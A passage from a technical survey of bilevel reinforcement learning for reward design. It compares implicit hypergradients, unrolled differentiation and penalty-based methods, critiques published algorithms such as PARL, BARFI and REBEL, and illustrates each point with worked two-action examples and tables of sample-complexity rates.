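The matrix $M$ measures how hard a change in the reward pushes on each policy parameter. The matrix of second derivatives $H$, called the Hessian, measures how quickly the agent's objective pushes back once the parameters move. Solving the equation gives the Jacobian of the best response, which holds the derivative of every policy parameter with respect to every reward parameter:

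$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=-H^{-1}M$$

Substituting it into the designer's gradient gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,H^{-1}M$$

We can test this on the two-action agent from the background section, which has a temperature of 0.5. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of the first action, then $p=\sigma(\theta)$ and the agent's gradient is $p(1-p)(x-1-0.5\,\theta)$. At a bonus of $x=1$, the best response is $\theta^*=0$, with $M=0.25$ and $H=-0.125$, so the log-odds rise by $-M/H=2$ for each unit of bonus. The designer's objective rises by 0.25 for each unit of $\theta$, so the influence term is $0.25\times 2=0.5$, which matches the softmax slope found earlier.

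The formula depends only on where training ends, so the designer can use any training algorithm and doesn't have to store its history. The obstacle is $H$. For a policy with a million parameters it has $10^{12}$ entries, about 4 terabytes in single precision. Designers avoid building it by solving $(-H)\,v=\nabla_\theta f$ for the single vector $v$ and then multiplying $v$ by $M$. Automatic differentiation software can multiply $H$ by a vector for roughly the cost of a few gradients, and the Neumann series turns such products into an inverse:

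$$(-H)^{-1}=\eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I+\eta H)^k$$

The series converges if every eigenvalue of $-H$ lies between 0 and $2/\eta$. In practice the designer has to stop after a few terms, and stopping too early can give the hypergradient the wrong sign. In the example with $\eta=1$, three terms give an influence of 0.165, five give 0.244 and twenty give 0.465, against a true value of 0.5. The direct derivative is −0.2, so a designer who stops at three terms gets a hypergradient of −0.035 and cuts the bonus when it should go up. With $\eta=8$, one term would be exact in this example. With many parameters, however, the most sharply curved direction limits $\eta$, and the number of terms needed then depends on the flattest direction.

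### What PARL's guarantee requires

Chakraborty and colleagues use this formula in PARL. Their algorithm, A-PARL, goes as follows:

1. Choose an initial reward and policy, and a step size for each.
2. Hold the reward fixed and improve the policy by $K$ gradient steps, estimating each gradient from $N$ sampled trajectories.
3. Treat the resulting policy as the best response and compute the hypergradient there. For preferences, the direct part is the ordinary reward-model gradient on comparisons of the new behaviour, plus the gradient of the regulariser. The influence part weights each label's log-likelihood by the rate at which the reward changes the probability of the compared behaviours.
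4. Move the reward one step along the hypergradient and go back to step 2, for $T$ rounds in all.

PARL maximises its outer objective, but step 4 of its pseudocode subtracts the hypergradient. The proofs treat both levels as minimisation, so an implementation of the problem as stated has to add the hypergradient instead.

The theorem bounds the squared size of the hypergradient, averaged over the $T$ rounds, by a constant divided by $T$. Halving the typical size of the hypergradient thus takes four times as many rounds. But $T$ counts only changes to the reward. In the proof, the agent takes one more policy step in each round than in the last, so a thousand rounds involve about 500,000 policy steps. Fewer would be enough, because the agent's error shrinks geometrically and a number of steps proportional to $\log T$ in every round would give the same rate. The analysis also doesn't count the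 samples needed, because it assumes oracles that return exact gradients, Hessians and mixed derivatives, which a real designer can only estimate from trajectories.

The other assumptions concern the shape of the agent's problem, and neural policies break most of them. The best response must be unique, but swapping two hidden units of a network changes its parameters without changing its behaviour. The log-probabilities of actions must also have bounded, smooth derivatives. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, have derivatives that jump, and for the Gaussian policies common in robot control, the gradient of the log-probability grows without limit as actions become less likely.

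The theorem also needs the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which keeps gradient ascent from stalling far from the optimum by requiring the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the agent's shortfall from its best value. Chakraborty and colleagues defend the condition for softmax policies, but it fails even for these without an entropy bonus, which their inner problem lacks. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy picks the better one with probability $p$. The shortfall is $1-p$ and the squared gradient is $p^2(1-p)^2$. Their ratio, $p^2(1-p)$, is below 0.01 at $p=0.99$ and goes to zero as the policy improves. The policy is optimal only at infinite log-odds, so there is no finite $\theta^*$ to differentiate. Adding an entropy bonus fixes this in the example.

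Finally, the eigenvalues of $H$ must stay at least a fixed distance from zero. In a network of rectified linear units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged, so the objective is exactly flat in that direction and $H$ has no inverse. This does little harm at an optimum, because the designer's objective is flat in the same direction and the terms of the Neumann series have no component along it. Directions that are nearly flat but do change behaviour do more harm, because dividing by a tiny curvature magnifies any error in the gradient.

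There is also a mistake in the Hessian that Chakraborty and colleagues use, both in the algorithm and in their defence of the eigenvalue assumption. For a single decision, the Hessian of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\big(\nabla^2\log\pi+\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^{\top}\big)\big]$$

and their formula has only the first of the two terms. If both actions pay 1, the agent earns 1 whatever it does and the true curvature is zero, but the shortened formula gives −0.25 when the agent picks each action half the time. If both pay −1 it gives +0.25, which would reverse the sign of the estimated influence term. Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of a reward model, so two models that fit the same comparisons equally well would give different hypergradients.

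The experiments used an approximate method that the theorem doesn't cover. According to the appendix, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. They obtained the gradients using first-order approximations and two software libraries for differentiating through training, TorchOpt and BOML. They don't say how many updates they differentiated through or which second-order terms they dropped. They report needing fewer samples than other preference-learning methods, but this result is evidence only for the approximate method.

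### Differentiating through recorded updates

Suppose the agent learns by gradient steps, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\nabla_\theta J(x,\theta_k)$. Write $D_k$ for the derivative of $\theta_k$ with respect to $x$. It starts at zero, because the initial parameters don't depend on the reward, and differentiating the update gives

$$D_{k+1}=(I+\alpha H_k)\,D_k+\alpha M_k$$

With exact gradients, $D_K$ is the exact derivative of the parameters that the agent reaches after $K$ updates, whether or not it has finished learning. Unrolling can therefore show that a reward speeds up learning. Implicit differentiation describes only the fully trained agent, so it cannot distinguish between two rewards that lead to the same final policy.

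Unrolling is limited because recording all of training is rarely practical. If the agent is already at its optimum, $H$ and $M$ stay constant and the recursion adds up to the first $K$ terms of the Neumann series, with $\alpha$ in place of $\eta$. In the example, three recorded updates with a step size of 1 therefore give the same influence of 0.165 and the same wrong sign. A designer who looks only a few updates ahead undervalues any reward whose effect builds up slowly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that most methods for learning rewards and update rules differentiate through training this way, often recording only one or a few updates.

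Hu and colleagues' method, BiPaRS (bilevel optimisation of parameterised reward shaping), learns the weights on a hand-made shaping term. They tried three approximations of the agent's response. One, meta-gradient learning, differentiates through only the latest update, so that $D=\alpha M$. Another, incremental meta-gradient learning, applies the full recursion and carries $D$ over from one round to the next. If the shaping weights change slowly, $D$ can approach the implicit answer, but the Hessian takes a lot of computation. For a simulated humanoid robot, Hu and colleagues shrank the policy network to two layers of 32 units and dropped the Hessian term. Without that term, nothing limits the growth of $D$. In the two-action example, it would grow by 0.25 at every update, reach the correct value of 2 after eight updates and keep growing.

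Their remaining method, explicit mapping, avoids differentiating through the policy parameters. The policy receives the current shaping weights as an extra input, and the designer differentiates the action probabilities with respect to that input. This takes little compute, but the network can learn how the weights affect the policy only from the values used during training, so the derivative is unreliable if those values barely vary.

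### Tests with helpful and harmful shaping terms

Hu and colleagues first tested the methods on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, where the true reward is −1 for letting the pole fall. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. When the shaping term added 0.1 for each push in the right direction, the agent improved from 170 steps to almost 200 in the version of the task with two possible actions. Simply adding the shaping term to the reward did about as well as learning its weights.

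The methods made a difference when the shaping term subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each push that reduced the pole's lean. Agents trained on the unweighted sum of the task and shaping rewards did badly throughout. With continuous actions, the two meta-gradient methods came close to the 180 or so steps that PPO reached without shaping, while explicit mapping reached 130. The learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. Hu and colleagues then used these weights from the start to train new agents, which ended up performing better than agents trained without shaping. However, explicit mapping did best, at about 170 steps, in a test with random shaping rewards and continuous actions, so the experiments don't show which approximation is preferable.

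Two details make the results less impressive. The learning rate for the weights was fifty times higher in the harmful and random tests than in the helpful one, so that the weights would move quickly from their starting value of 1. A designer who doesn't know whether a shaping term is harmful wouldn't know to do this. Also, when the shaping term was good everywhere or bad everywhere, a single weight for all states learned faster than any of the three methods. It fell behind only when the term was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left. A designer should probably start with one weight, and can then estimate the slope by training the agent twice, without a hypergradient.

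In harder tests on five simulated robots, the shaping term rewarded gentle movement, which conflicted with the true reward. On the one-legged Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods did far better than the alternatives. The agents first reduced the force in their joints, then increased it as the weights changed.

Gupta and colleagues use implicit differentiation for a similar purpose, in a method called BARFI. Its reward is

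$$r_x(s,a)=x_1(s,a)+x_2(s)\,\bar r(s,a)+x_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

where $\bar r$ is the task reward and $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the designer's hand-made bonus. The outer level also chooses the agent's discount factor and pays a penalty for a high one. The penalty compensates for the blindness of implicit gradients to learning speed. An agent that looks only a short way ahead can learn a good policy only if the reward gives prompt and accurate feedback, so the penalty favours rewards of that kind. Each round of training starts from the policy that the previous round produced, which saves time.

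The table gives average scores on cart-pole, where the maximum is 500, and on a task where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

| Way of using the bonus | Cart-pole, helpful bonus | Cart-pole, harmful bonus | Car, helpful bonus | Car, partly helpful bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination (BARFI) | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based form | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

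On the cart-pole, learning the combination lowers the score by about 12 points when the bonus is good and raises it by about 466 when the bonus is bad. A designer who has any doubt about the bonus therefore has good reason to learn the combination.

Gupta and colleagues trace the failure in the potential-based row to the cart-pole bonuses, which depended on the action. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee that potential-based shaping is safe covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. The cancellation described in the background section shows why the failure is so complete. Summing the shaping terms along a trajectory now leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$ instead of $-\Phi(s)$, so the agent compares actions by their value minus their bonus. A bonus therefore discourages the action it is attached to, whether good or bad, which would explain both the 9 and the 500.

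Gupta and colleagues make a fairer criticism of the standard form. They prove that a state-based potential leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged but can increase the update's variance. If every action in a one-step task pays 1 and the state's potential is 3, the agent trains on a reward of −2, and the variance of its update is four times as large. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that shaping can harm learning even when it preserves the optimal policy. The variance result supports that conclusion, but the cart-pole scores don't, because the shaping used there did not preserve the optimal policy.

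Gupta and colleagues also examined the learned reward. In a grid with 100 points at the goal and a bonus of 50 for entering the centre, an agent trained on the sum of the two can keep collecting the bonus by circling the centre forever. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus, turning it into a penalty. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot rewarded for moving forward and penalised for effort, every method learned with the usual effort penalty. When that penalty was four times as large, only BARFI and an unrolled version of it made progress.

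They also proved that a sufficiently flexible reward can cancel some biases in the agent's own learning rule, such as the bias caused by the common practice of leaving a discount factor out of the policy gradient. The same effect appeared in Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird, where an adjusted reward made up for poor planning. The proof shows only that such a reward exists, so the optimiser still has to find it.

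### Memory, compute and bias

The computational requirements below are for one reward update, with $n$ policy parameters and $m$ reward parameters. They leave out constant factors, batch size and the agent's training.

| Method | Memory | Compute | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, building and inverting $H$ | $n^2$ | $n^3$ | Agent has not finished training |
| Implicit, $k$ Neumann terms | $n+m$ | $kn+m$ | Unfinished training and missing terms |
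| Unrolling $K$ updates | $Kn+m$ | $K(n+m)$ | Effects that take more than $K$ updates |
| Latest update only | $n+m$ | $n+m$ | Same, with $K=1$ |
| Carrying $D$ forward | $nm$ | $nm$ | $D$ lags behind changes in the reward |
| Explicit mapping | $n+m$ | $n+m$ | Policy has seen too few different weights |

Hu and colleagues say the computation needed to carry $D$ forward scales as $n^3$, because they count the whole Hessian. Multiplying $H$ by the $m$ columns of $D$ one at a time reduces this to $nm$. For a million policy parameters and a thousand reward parameters, $D$ takes 4 gigabytes of memory. A hundred recorded updates take 400 megabytes for the parameters alone, and the Neumann method needs only a few vectors of 4 megabytes each. Gupta and colleagues measured both versions of BARFI and found that unrolling became more demanding as the number of updates grew, and eventually impractical,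 so they recommend the implicit version.

Implicit differentiation with Hessian-vector products is the better default for an agent that trains close to convergence. Unrolling is a better fit when the agent will stop early or when the whole purpose of shaping is faster learning, because it measures how the reward affects the agent over the updates it actually makes. This requires that the designer can unroll enough updates.

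All the methods that need a Hessian can make the same error. Software that differentiates an ordinary policy-gradient update treats the sampled trajectories as fixed, although changing the policy would have changed them, so it leaves out the same term that PARL's formula does. BARFI's Hessian also holds the data fixed, which is correct for an agent that learns from a stored batch but not for one that keeps collecting its own experience.

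### Checking the gradient

The most direct check is to change the reward and retrain. The designer picks a direction $u$ in the space of reward parameters, trains one agent with $x+\epsilon u$ and another with $x-\epsilon u$, and compares

$$\frac{F(x+\epsilon u)-F(x-\epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}$$

with the component of the hypergradient along $u$. In the two-action example, bonuses of 1.1 and 0.9 give objectives of 0.330 and 0.270, so the slope is 0.298. That agrees with the exact hypergradient of 0.3 and exposes the three-term estimate of −0.035.

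Each direction requires two training runs, so a designer with thousands of reward parameters can test only a few random directions. Noise also limits the precision. If each score has a standard error of 0.01, a step of $\epsilon=0.1$ gives the slope a standard error of 0.07, and a step of 0.01 gives 0.7, which is too large to be useful. Using the same random seeds in both runs often reduces this error. Gradients from unrolling are worth checking twice, once by retraining for only the $K$ recorded updates, which tests the code, and once by retraining to convergence, which shows how much the truncation matters.

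Cheaper checks can narrow down the cause of a disagreement:

| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The hypergradient changes when the agent trains for longer | The agent is not at its best response | Measure the agent's own gradient and train until the hypergradient settles |
| It changes with more series terms or recorded updates | Truncation | Double the number; for the implicit method, also compute how far $-Hv$ is from $\nabla_\theta f$ |
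| Successive series terms grow | $\eta$ is too large, or the policy is not at a maximum | Estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $-H$ |
| It changes when every reward goes up by the same constant | The Hessian lacks a term | Repeat with episodes of fixed length, where a constant cannot affect the best policy |
| A potential-based term seems to have influence | Noise or an error in $M$ | Add one such term to the reward; its true influence is zero |
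| The sign differs between batches | Sampling noise | Use larger batches, and separate ones for $\nabla_\theta f$, $H$ and $M$ |
| Agents trained on the same reward behave differently | Several best responses | Retrain from several seeds; if they disagree, raise the temperature |

Damping, a common remedy for an unstable inverse, adds a constant to every eigenvalue of $-H$, which also shrinks the influence term. In the example, a damping of 0.125 halves the influence from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves a hypergradient of only 0.05, so slightly more damping would reverse its sign. The designer should repeat the finite-difference comparison after adding damping.

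## Replacing the agent's problem with a penalty

The methods in the last section need the Hessian because they differentiate the agent's best response. A designer can avoid that derivative by choosing the reward and the policy together, and subtracting a penalty when the policy falls short of the best response. If the penalty is large enough, the result is close to the bilevel solution.

### Charging for the agent's shortfall

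Write $J^*(x)=\max_\theta J(x,\theta)$ for the highest value that the agent can reach under the reward with parameters $x$. A policy is a best response exactly when $J(x,\theta)=J^*(x)$, so the bilevel problem is to maximise $f(x,\theta)$ over both variables subject to that equation. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, drop the equation and charge $\lambda$ for each unit of shortfall:

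$$\max_{x,\theta}\; f(x,\theta)-\lambda\,\big[J^*(x)-J(x,\theta)\big]$$

They call the bracket the value penalty. (They state both levels as minimisation, so their signs are reversed.)

A large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to optimal under the chosen reward. At a solution of the penalised problem, the designer could keep the reward and switch to the best response, which would remove the penalty. Since the switch can't improve the total, the penalty is at most what the designer would lose in $f$. If $f$ varies by at most $C$, the policy's shortfall from the best response is therefore at most $C/\lambda$. The penalised solution is also optimistic. Its value is never lower than that of the true bilevel solution, which is one of the candidates and has no penalty. It is usually higher, because the policy can move away from the best response in a direction that increases $f$.

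That argument covers global solutions, but optimisers usually find local ones. For policies that are tables of action probabilities, Shen and colleagues prove that a large shortfall always comes with a large gradient, so local solutions also have a small shortfall if $\lambda$ is large enough. The constant in this result is $(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest starting probability of any state. They print its reciprocal in their lemma for a single agent, but give the correct constant in their version for games. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 equally likely starting states, the constant is 0.0001, so the $\lambda$ that guarantees a given shortfall is 10,000 times larger than it would be if the constant were 1.

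Shen and colleagues also propose a Bellman penalty, which examines one decision at a time and assumes optimal behaviour afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\Big[V^*(s)-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q^*(s,a)-\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s))\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the optimal values under the current reward. With an entropy bonus, the bracket equals $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ in that state. The value penalty adds up the same divergence along the policy's own trajectories:

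$$J^*(x)-J(x,\theta)=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

So the penalties differ only in how they weight the states. The value penalty gives no weight to states that the policy never reaches, whereas the Bellman penalty weights each state by its starting probability, so the starting distribution must cover every state. But the Bellman penalty curves upwards at a known minimum rate as the policy moves away from the best response, so the designer needs a $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ instead of $1/\delta$ to keep it below $\delta$.

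### The gradient

The awkward part of the value penalty is $J^*(x)$, because the best response moves when $x$ changes. But at the best response the agent's objective is flat in $\theta$, so this movement has no first-order effect on $J^*$, and its derivative is just $\partial J/\partial x$ at $\theta^*(x)$. The two gradients that the designer follows are then

$$G_x=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\lambda\Big[\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(x,\theta)-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(x,\theta^*)\Big],\qquad G_\theta=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\lambda\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}$$

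Neither $G_x$ nor $G_\theta$ contains a second derivative. If $x$ affects only the reward, $\partial J/\partial x$ is the expected discounted sum of $\nabla_x r_x$ along the policy's trajectories. For example, if the reward is a sum of speed and energy use weighted by $x$, the bracket in $G_x$ is the difference between the two policies' expected discounted totals of speed and energy use. $G_\theta$ is an ordinary policy gradient for the mixed objective $f+\lambda J$.

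The influence term is still present. A policy that is optimal for the mixed objective differs from the best response by about $-\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. This difference changes $\partial J/\partial x$ by the mixed derivative $M$ times the difference, and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives $-\nabla_\theta f\,H^{-1}M$, the influence term from the last section. Training a second policy therefore lets the designer approximate this term without inverting the Hessian, with an error that shrinks as $1/\lambda$.

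Shen and colleagues turn these gradients into an algorithm called PBRL:

1. Choose a starting reward, a starting policy for the mixed objective, a penalty weight $\lambda$ and a step size.
2. Hold the reward fixed and train a separate policy on it until that policy is close to the best response.
3. Run both policies and estimate $G_x$ and $G_\theta$ from their trajectories.
4. Move the reward and the mixed policy one step along these gradients, and bring any parameter that has left its allowed range back inside it.
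5. Return to step 2.

The largest safe step size is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a heavier penalty requires more updates. Reducing the squared gradient to size $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ updates, up to logarithmic factors.

### The bonus example with two penalty weights

In the two-action example, the designer adds a bonus $x$ to an action that the agent would otherwise avoid. If $p$ is the mixed policy's probability of that action and $p^*(x)$ the best response, the gradient for the bonus is

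$$G_x=-0.2+\lambda\,\big[p-p^*(x)\big]$$

If the algorithm starts with both policies at the best response, the bracket is zero and the first step lowers the bonus. The influence appears only after the mixed policy has moved ahead of the best response. With the bonus fixed at $x$, the mixed policy ends up at $p^*(x+1/\lambda)$, because adding the designer's value of 1 to $\lambda$ times the agent's reward has the same effect as raising the bonus by $1/\lambda$. The penalty method therefore estimates the slope of $p^*$ from its values at two bonuses $1/\lambda$ apart. At a bonus of 1, the estimate is 0.381 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.498 for $\lambda=10$, compared with a true influence of 0.5.

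The table shows where each weight leads if the designer solves the penalised problem exactly.

| | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=10$ | Bilevel solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 1.57 | 1.98 | 2.03 |
| Mixed policy takes the desired action | 96% | 90% | 89% |
| Agent trained on that bonus takes it | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Designer's objective under the mixed policy | 0.644 | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Designer's objective after the agent trains on the bonus | 0.444 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
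| Agent's shortfall under the mixed policy | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0 |

With the lighter penalty, the designer's objective appears to score better than at the bilevel optimum, but it scores worse once a real agent trains on the bonus. A designer should therefore judge the reward by training a new agent on it alone, not by the mixed policy's score.

The general bounds require a much larger $\lambda$ than is needed here. With bonuses between 0 and 3, $\lambda=10$ is enough to keep the shortfall to at most 0.001. The value-penalty bound requires 2,000 and the Bellman bound about 45, although the two penalties are identical for a single decision. In practice, a designer can double $\lambda$ until the retrained agent's result stops changing.

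Starting with a light penalty can also help with flat regions. When the temperature was 0.1 and the bonus started at zero, the exact hypergradient was −0.20 and the designer stayed at zero. With $\lambda=1$ the gradient at the same point is +0.30, because the two policies correspond to bonuses of 0 and 1, and the agent behaves very differently under them. The designer can follow that gradient to a bonus of about 1.14 and then raise $\lambda$, which leads towards the optimum of about 1.39. Starting with $\lambda=10$ would leave the designer stuck again. The light penalty works here because the flat region is narrower than $1/\lambda$, which a designer usually can't know in advance.

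### The designer must control training

In a penalty method, the designer updates a policy on $f+\lambda J$, a mixture of the designer's objective and the agent's. An independent agent, such as a contractor or another company's software, optimises only its own objective and has no reason to train on the mixture. Penalty methods, like implicit differentiation and unrolling, therefore suit agents that the designer trains in-house. They need less from the software than those two methods because ordinary policy gradients are enough, but the designer must train and store two policies instead of one.

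### When the inner problem is a game

Sometimes the reward affects two agents in a zero-sum Markov game, where both act in the same environment and one's gain is the other's loss. The inner problem is then to find an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. One agent's shortfall no longer measures the distance from a solution, because each agent's best response depends on the other's policy.

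The Nikaido-Isoda function replaces it. If player 1 minimises $J$ and player 2 maximises it, the function adds up what each could gain by switching to a best response:

$$g(x,\pi_1,\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_2'}J(x,\pi_1,\pi_2')-\min_{\pi_1'}J(x,\pi_1',\pi_2)$$

The function $g$ is zero only at an equilibrium. Suppose two players each show a coin, and player 2 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If player 1 shows heads 70% of the time and player 2 shows heads half the time, player 2 averages 0 per round but could average 0.4 by always showing heads. Player 1 can't gain by changing strategy, so $g=0.4$.

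Shen and colleagues proposed this function as a penalty, but proved convergence only for the penalised problem with exact gradients. In *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zheng, King and Lu (2026) give a method called PANDA and prove that it converges for the original bilevel problem with gradients estimated from sampled trajectories. PANDA trains four policies, the current pair and a best responder to each. At each step, the responders improve against the current pair, and the pair moves to reduce $g$ while raising the designer's objective. After a number of steps proportional to $\log\lambda$, the designer updates the reward once. Reaching an average squared gradient of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward updates and $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

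An experiment with five states and three actions per player shows the same trade-off as the bonus example. With $\lambda=1$, the designer's score was fairly high but the players were far from equilibrium. With $\lambda=4$ or 10, the players were close to equilibrium, but $\lambda=10$ slightly lowered the designer's score. In a second experiment, a sentinel chased an intruder on a grid, and the designer wanted the sentinel to keep out of six restricted cells. The sentinel visited those cells less often with PANDA than with three earlier methods using the same number of trajectories. Zheng and colleagues averaged the results over only three random seeds.

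The order of the rate leaves out large constants. PANDA's proof relies on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which relates the size of the gradient to the gap between the current and optimal values. Zheng and colleagues derive a formula for the constant in that condition when the designer's objective is absent. For five equally likely starting states, a discount of 0.9, temperatures of 0.5 and a smallest action probability of 0.01, the formula gives $4\times10^{-8}$. The theorem's step size shrinks with the fifth power of such constants, so its settings are unusable in practice.

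### Why the number of samples grows so fast

The $1/\varepsilon^3$ comes from dividing a small difference by a small number, which amplifies the sampling noise. The penalty's bias contributes about $1/\lambda^2$ to the squared gradient, so the designer needs $\lambda\approx1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. But $G_x$ also multiplies the sampling noise by $\lambda$, so with $B$ independent trajectories the noise contributes about $\lambda^2/B$. Keeping that contribution near $\varepsilon$ requires $B$ to be of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ in each of $1/\varepsilon$ updates. Ignoring constants, a target of $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes 100 updates with 10,000 trajectories each. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proves the same $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate for a single agent with continuous states and actions.

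Two papers reduce the rate to $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) replaces the penalty with the softmax formula for the best response, which avoids dividing by $1/\lambda$. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) keeps the difference between two policies but evaluates both on the same trajectories, reweighting each trajectory by its probability under each policy.

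In the bonus example, sharing samples between the two policies greatly reduces the number needed. To estimate the influence at a bonus of 1 with a standard error of 0.05 when $\lambda=10$, the designer needs about 20,000 decisions from each policy if the samples are independent, but only about 100 in total if they are drawn from the best response and reweighted. At $\lambda=100$, independent sampling requires about 2 million decisions from each policy, while reweighting still requires about 100 in total, because the weights move closer to 1 as the policies move closer together.

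Most penalty methods train the inner policies nearly to convergence before each reward update, and the designer must fix the target accuracy beforehand to know how long to train. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead update everything in a single loop, with the reward changing more slowly than the policies, and the accuracy keeps improving for as long as the loop runs. They also gradually lower the entropy bonus to zero, so that the result applies to an agent without one. Their bound on the number of samples in that case is of order $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, or $10^{20}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants.

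In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the target for the squared gradient, and the rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | States and actions | Samples | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, PBRL | Finite | No bound; $\lambda/\varepsilon$ updates | Near-exact best response each round; covers only the penalised problem |
| Yang and colleagues | Finite | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | Entropy bonus; uses the softmax formula instead of a penalty |
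| Gaur, Singh and colleagues | Continuous | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the penalised objective |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | Finite | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Every state can be a starting state; extra conditions on the Hessian |
| Zeng and colleagues, vanishing bonus | Finite | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | Every state can be a starting state; bonus falls on a set schedule |
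| Zheng and colleagues, PANDA | Finite, two players | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Entropy bonus; minimum action probability; Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition |
| Saxena and colleagues | Continuous | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Policy network can come close to the softmax best response |
| Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal | Continuous states, finite actions | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Strong KL penalty; conditions on the networks at the start of training |

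Published comparisons disagree about how many updates PBRL needs. Zheng and colleagues list $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$, while others list $\varepsilon^{-1}$. Both rates follow from $\lambda/\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The rate is $\varepsilon^{-1}$ if $\lambda$ is fixed, and $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$ if $\lambda$ grows as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to bring the penalised problem closer to the original.

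When choosing a method, the assumptions matter more than the exponents in the convergence rates. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal construct a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability but has a suboptimal point where the gradient is zero. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition fails there, so rates that assume it don't cover neural policies in general. Their own theorem avoids the assumption by using a KL penalty strong enough to make the agent's problem well curved near the reference policy. However, the theorem then covers only the best response within that neighbourhood, which may not be the best one overall.

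### REBEL's single extra term

Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, shorten the penalty until it fits into ordinary reward modelling. They begin with the value penalty and take PARL's preference objective as $f$. If all rewards are non-negative, then $J(x,\theta)$ is too, and removing it from the penalised objective leaves a lower bound, $f-\lambda J^*(x)$. They then use the current policy $\pi_k$ in place of the best response. With $L(x)$ as the usual reward-model loss on the comparisons collected so far, the designer minimises

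$$L(x)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The extra term is the current policy's value under the new reward. Estimating it takes almost no computation, because the designer already has trajectories from that policy.

The approximation drops the comparison between two policies, which made the penalty work. In the full version, the penalty and its gradient with respect to the reward both vanish when the policy is a best response. In REBEL, the penalty at that point is $\lambda J^*(x)$, and it keeps pushing down the reward for whatever the agent currently does. The comparison also supplied the influence term, so without it the penalty doesn't estimate how a change in the reward would change the agent's behaviour. The penalty also falls whenever every reward drops by the same constant. Such a shift doesn't affect preference comparisons, so the designer must keep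 the rewards within fixed limits.

The sign of the term is also inconsistent. In the derivation, the term lowers the current policy's value, but according to the accompanying explanation, it favours rewards under which that policy earns more, so that the new reward stays close to the old one. The printed loss doesn't show which sign is intended, because it minimises the log-likelihood when it should maximise it.

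The choice of sign has a large effect in the earlier case with two behaviours, where the ordinary fit scores A higher than B by 2 and the agent picks A 88% of the time. Suppose B's score is fixed at zero, the fit uses only comparisons of A with B, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. One refit with the derived sign narrows the gap to 1.34, and the agent picks A 79% of the time. With the opposite sign, the gap widens to 3.44 and the agent picks A 97% of the time. *REBEL* reports faster learning than two preference-learning methods on simulated robots, but a designer trying to reproduce that result would have to try both signs.

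## Estimating the hypergradient from the agent's trajectories

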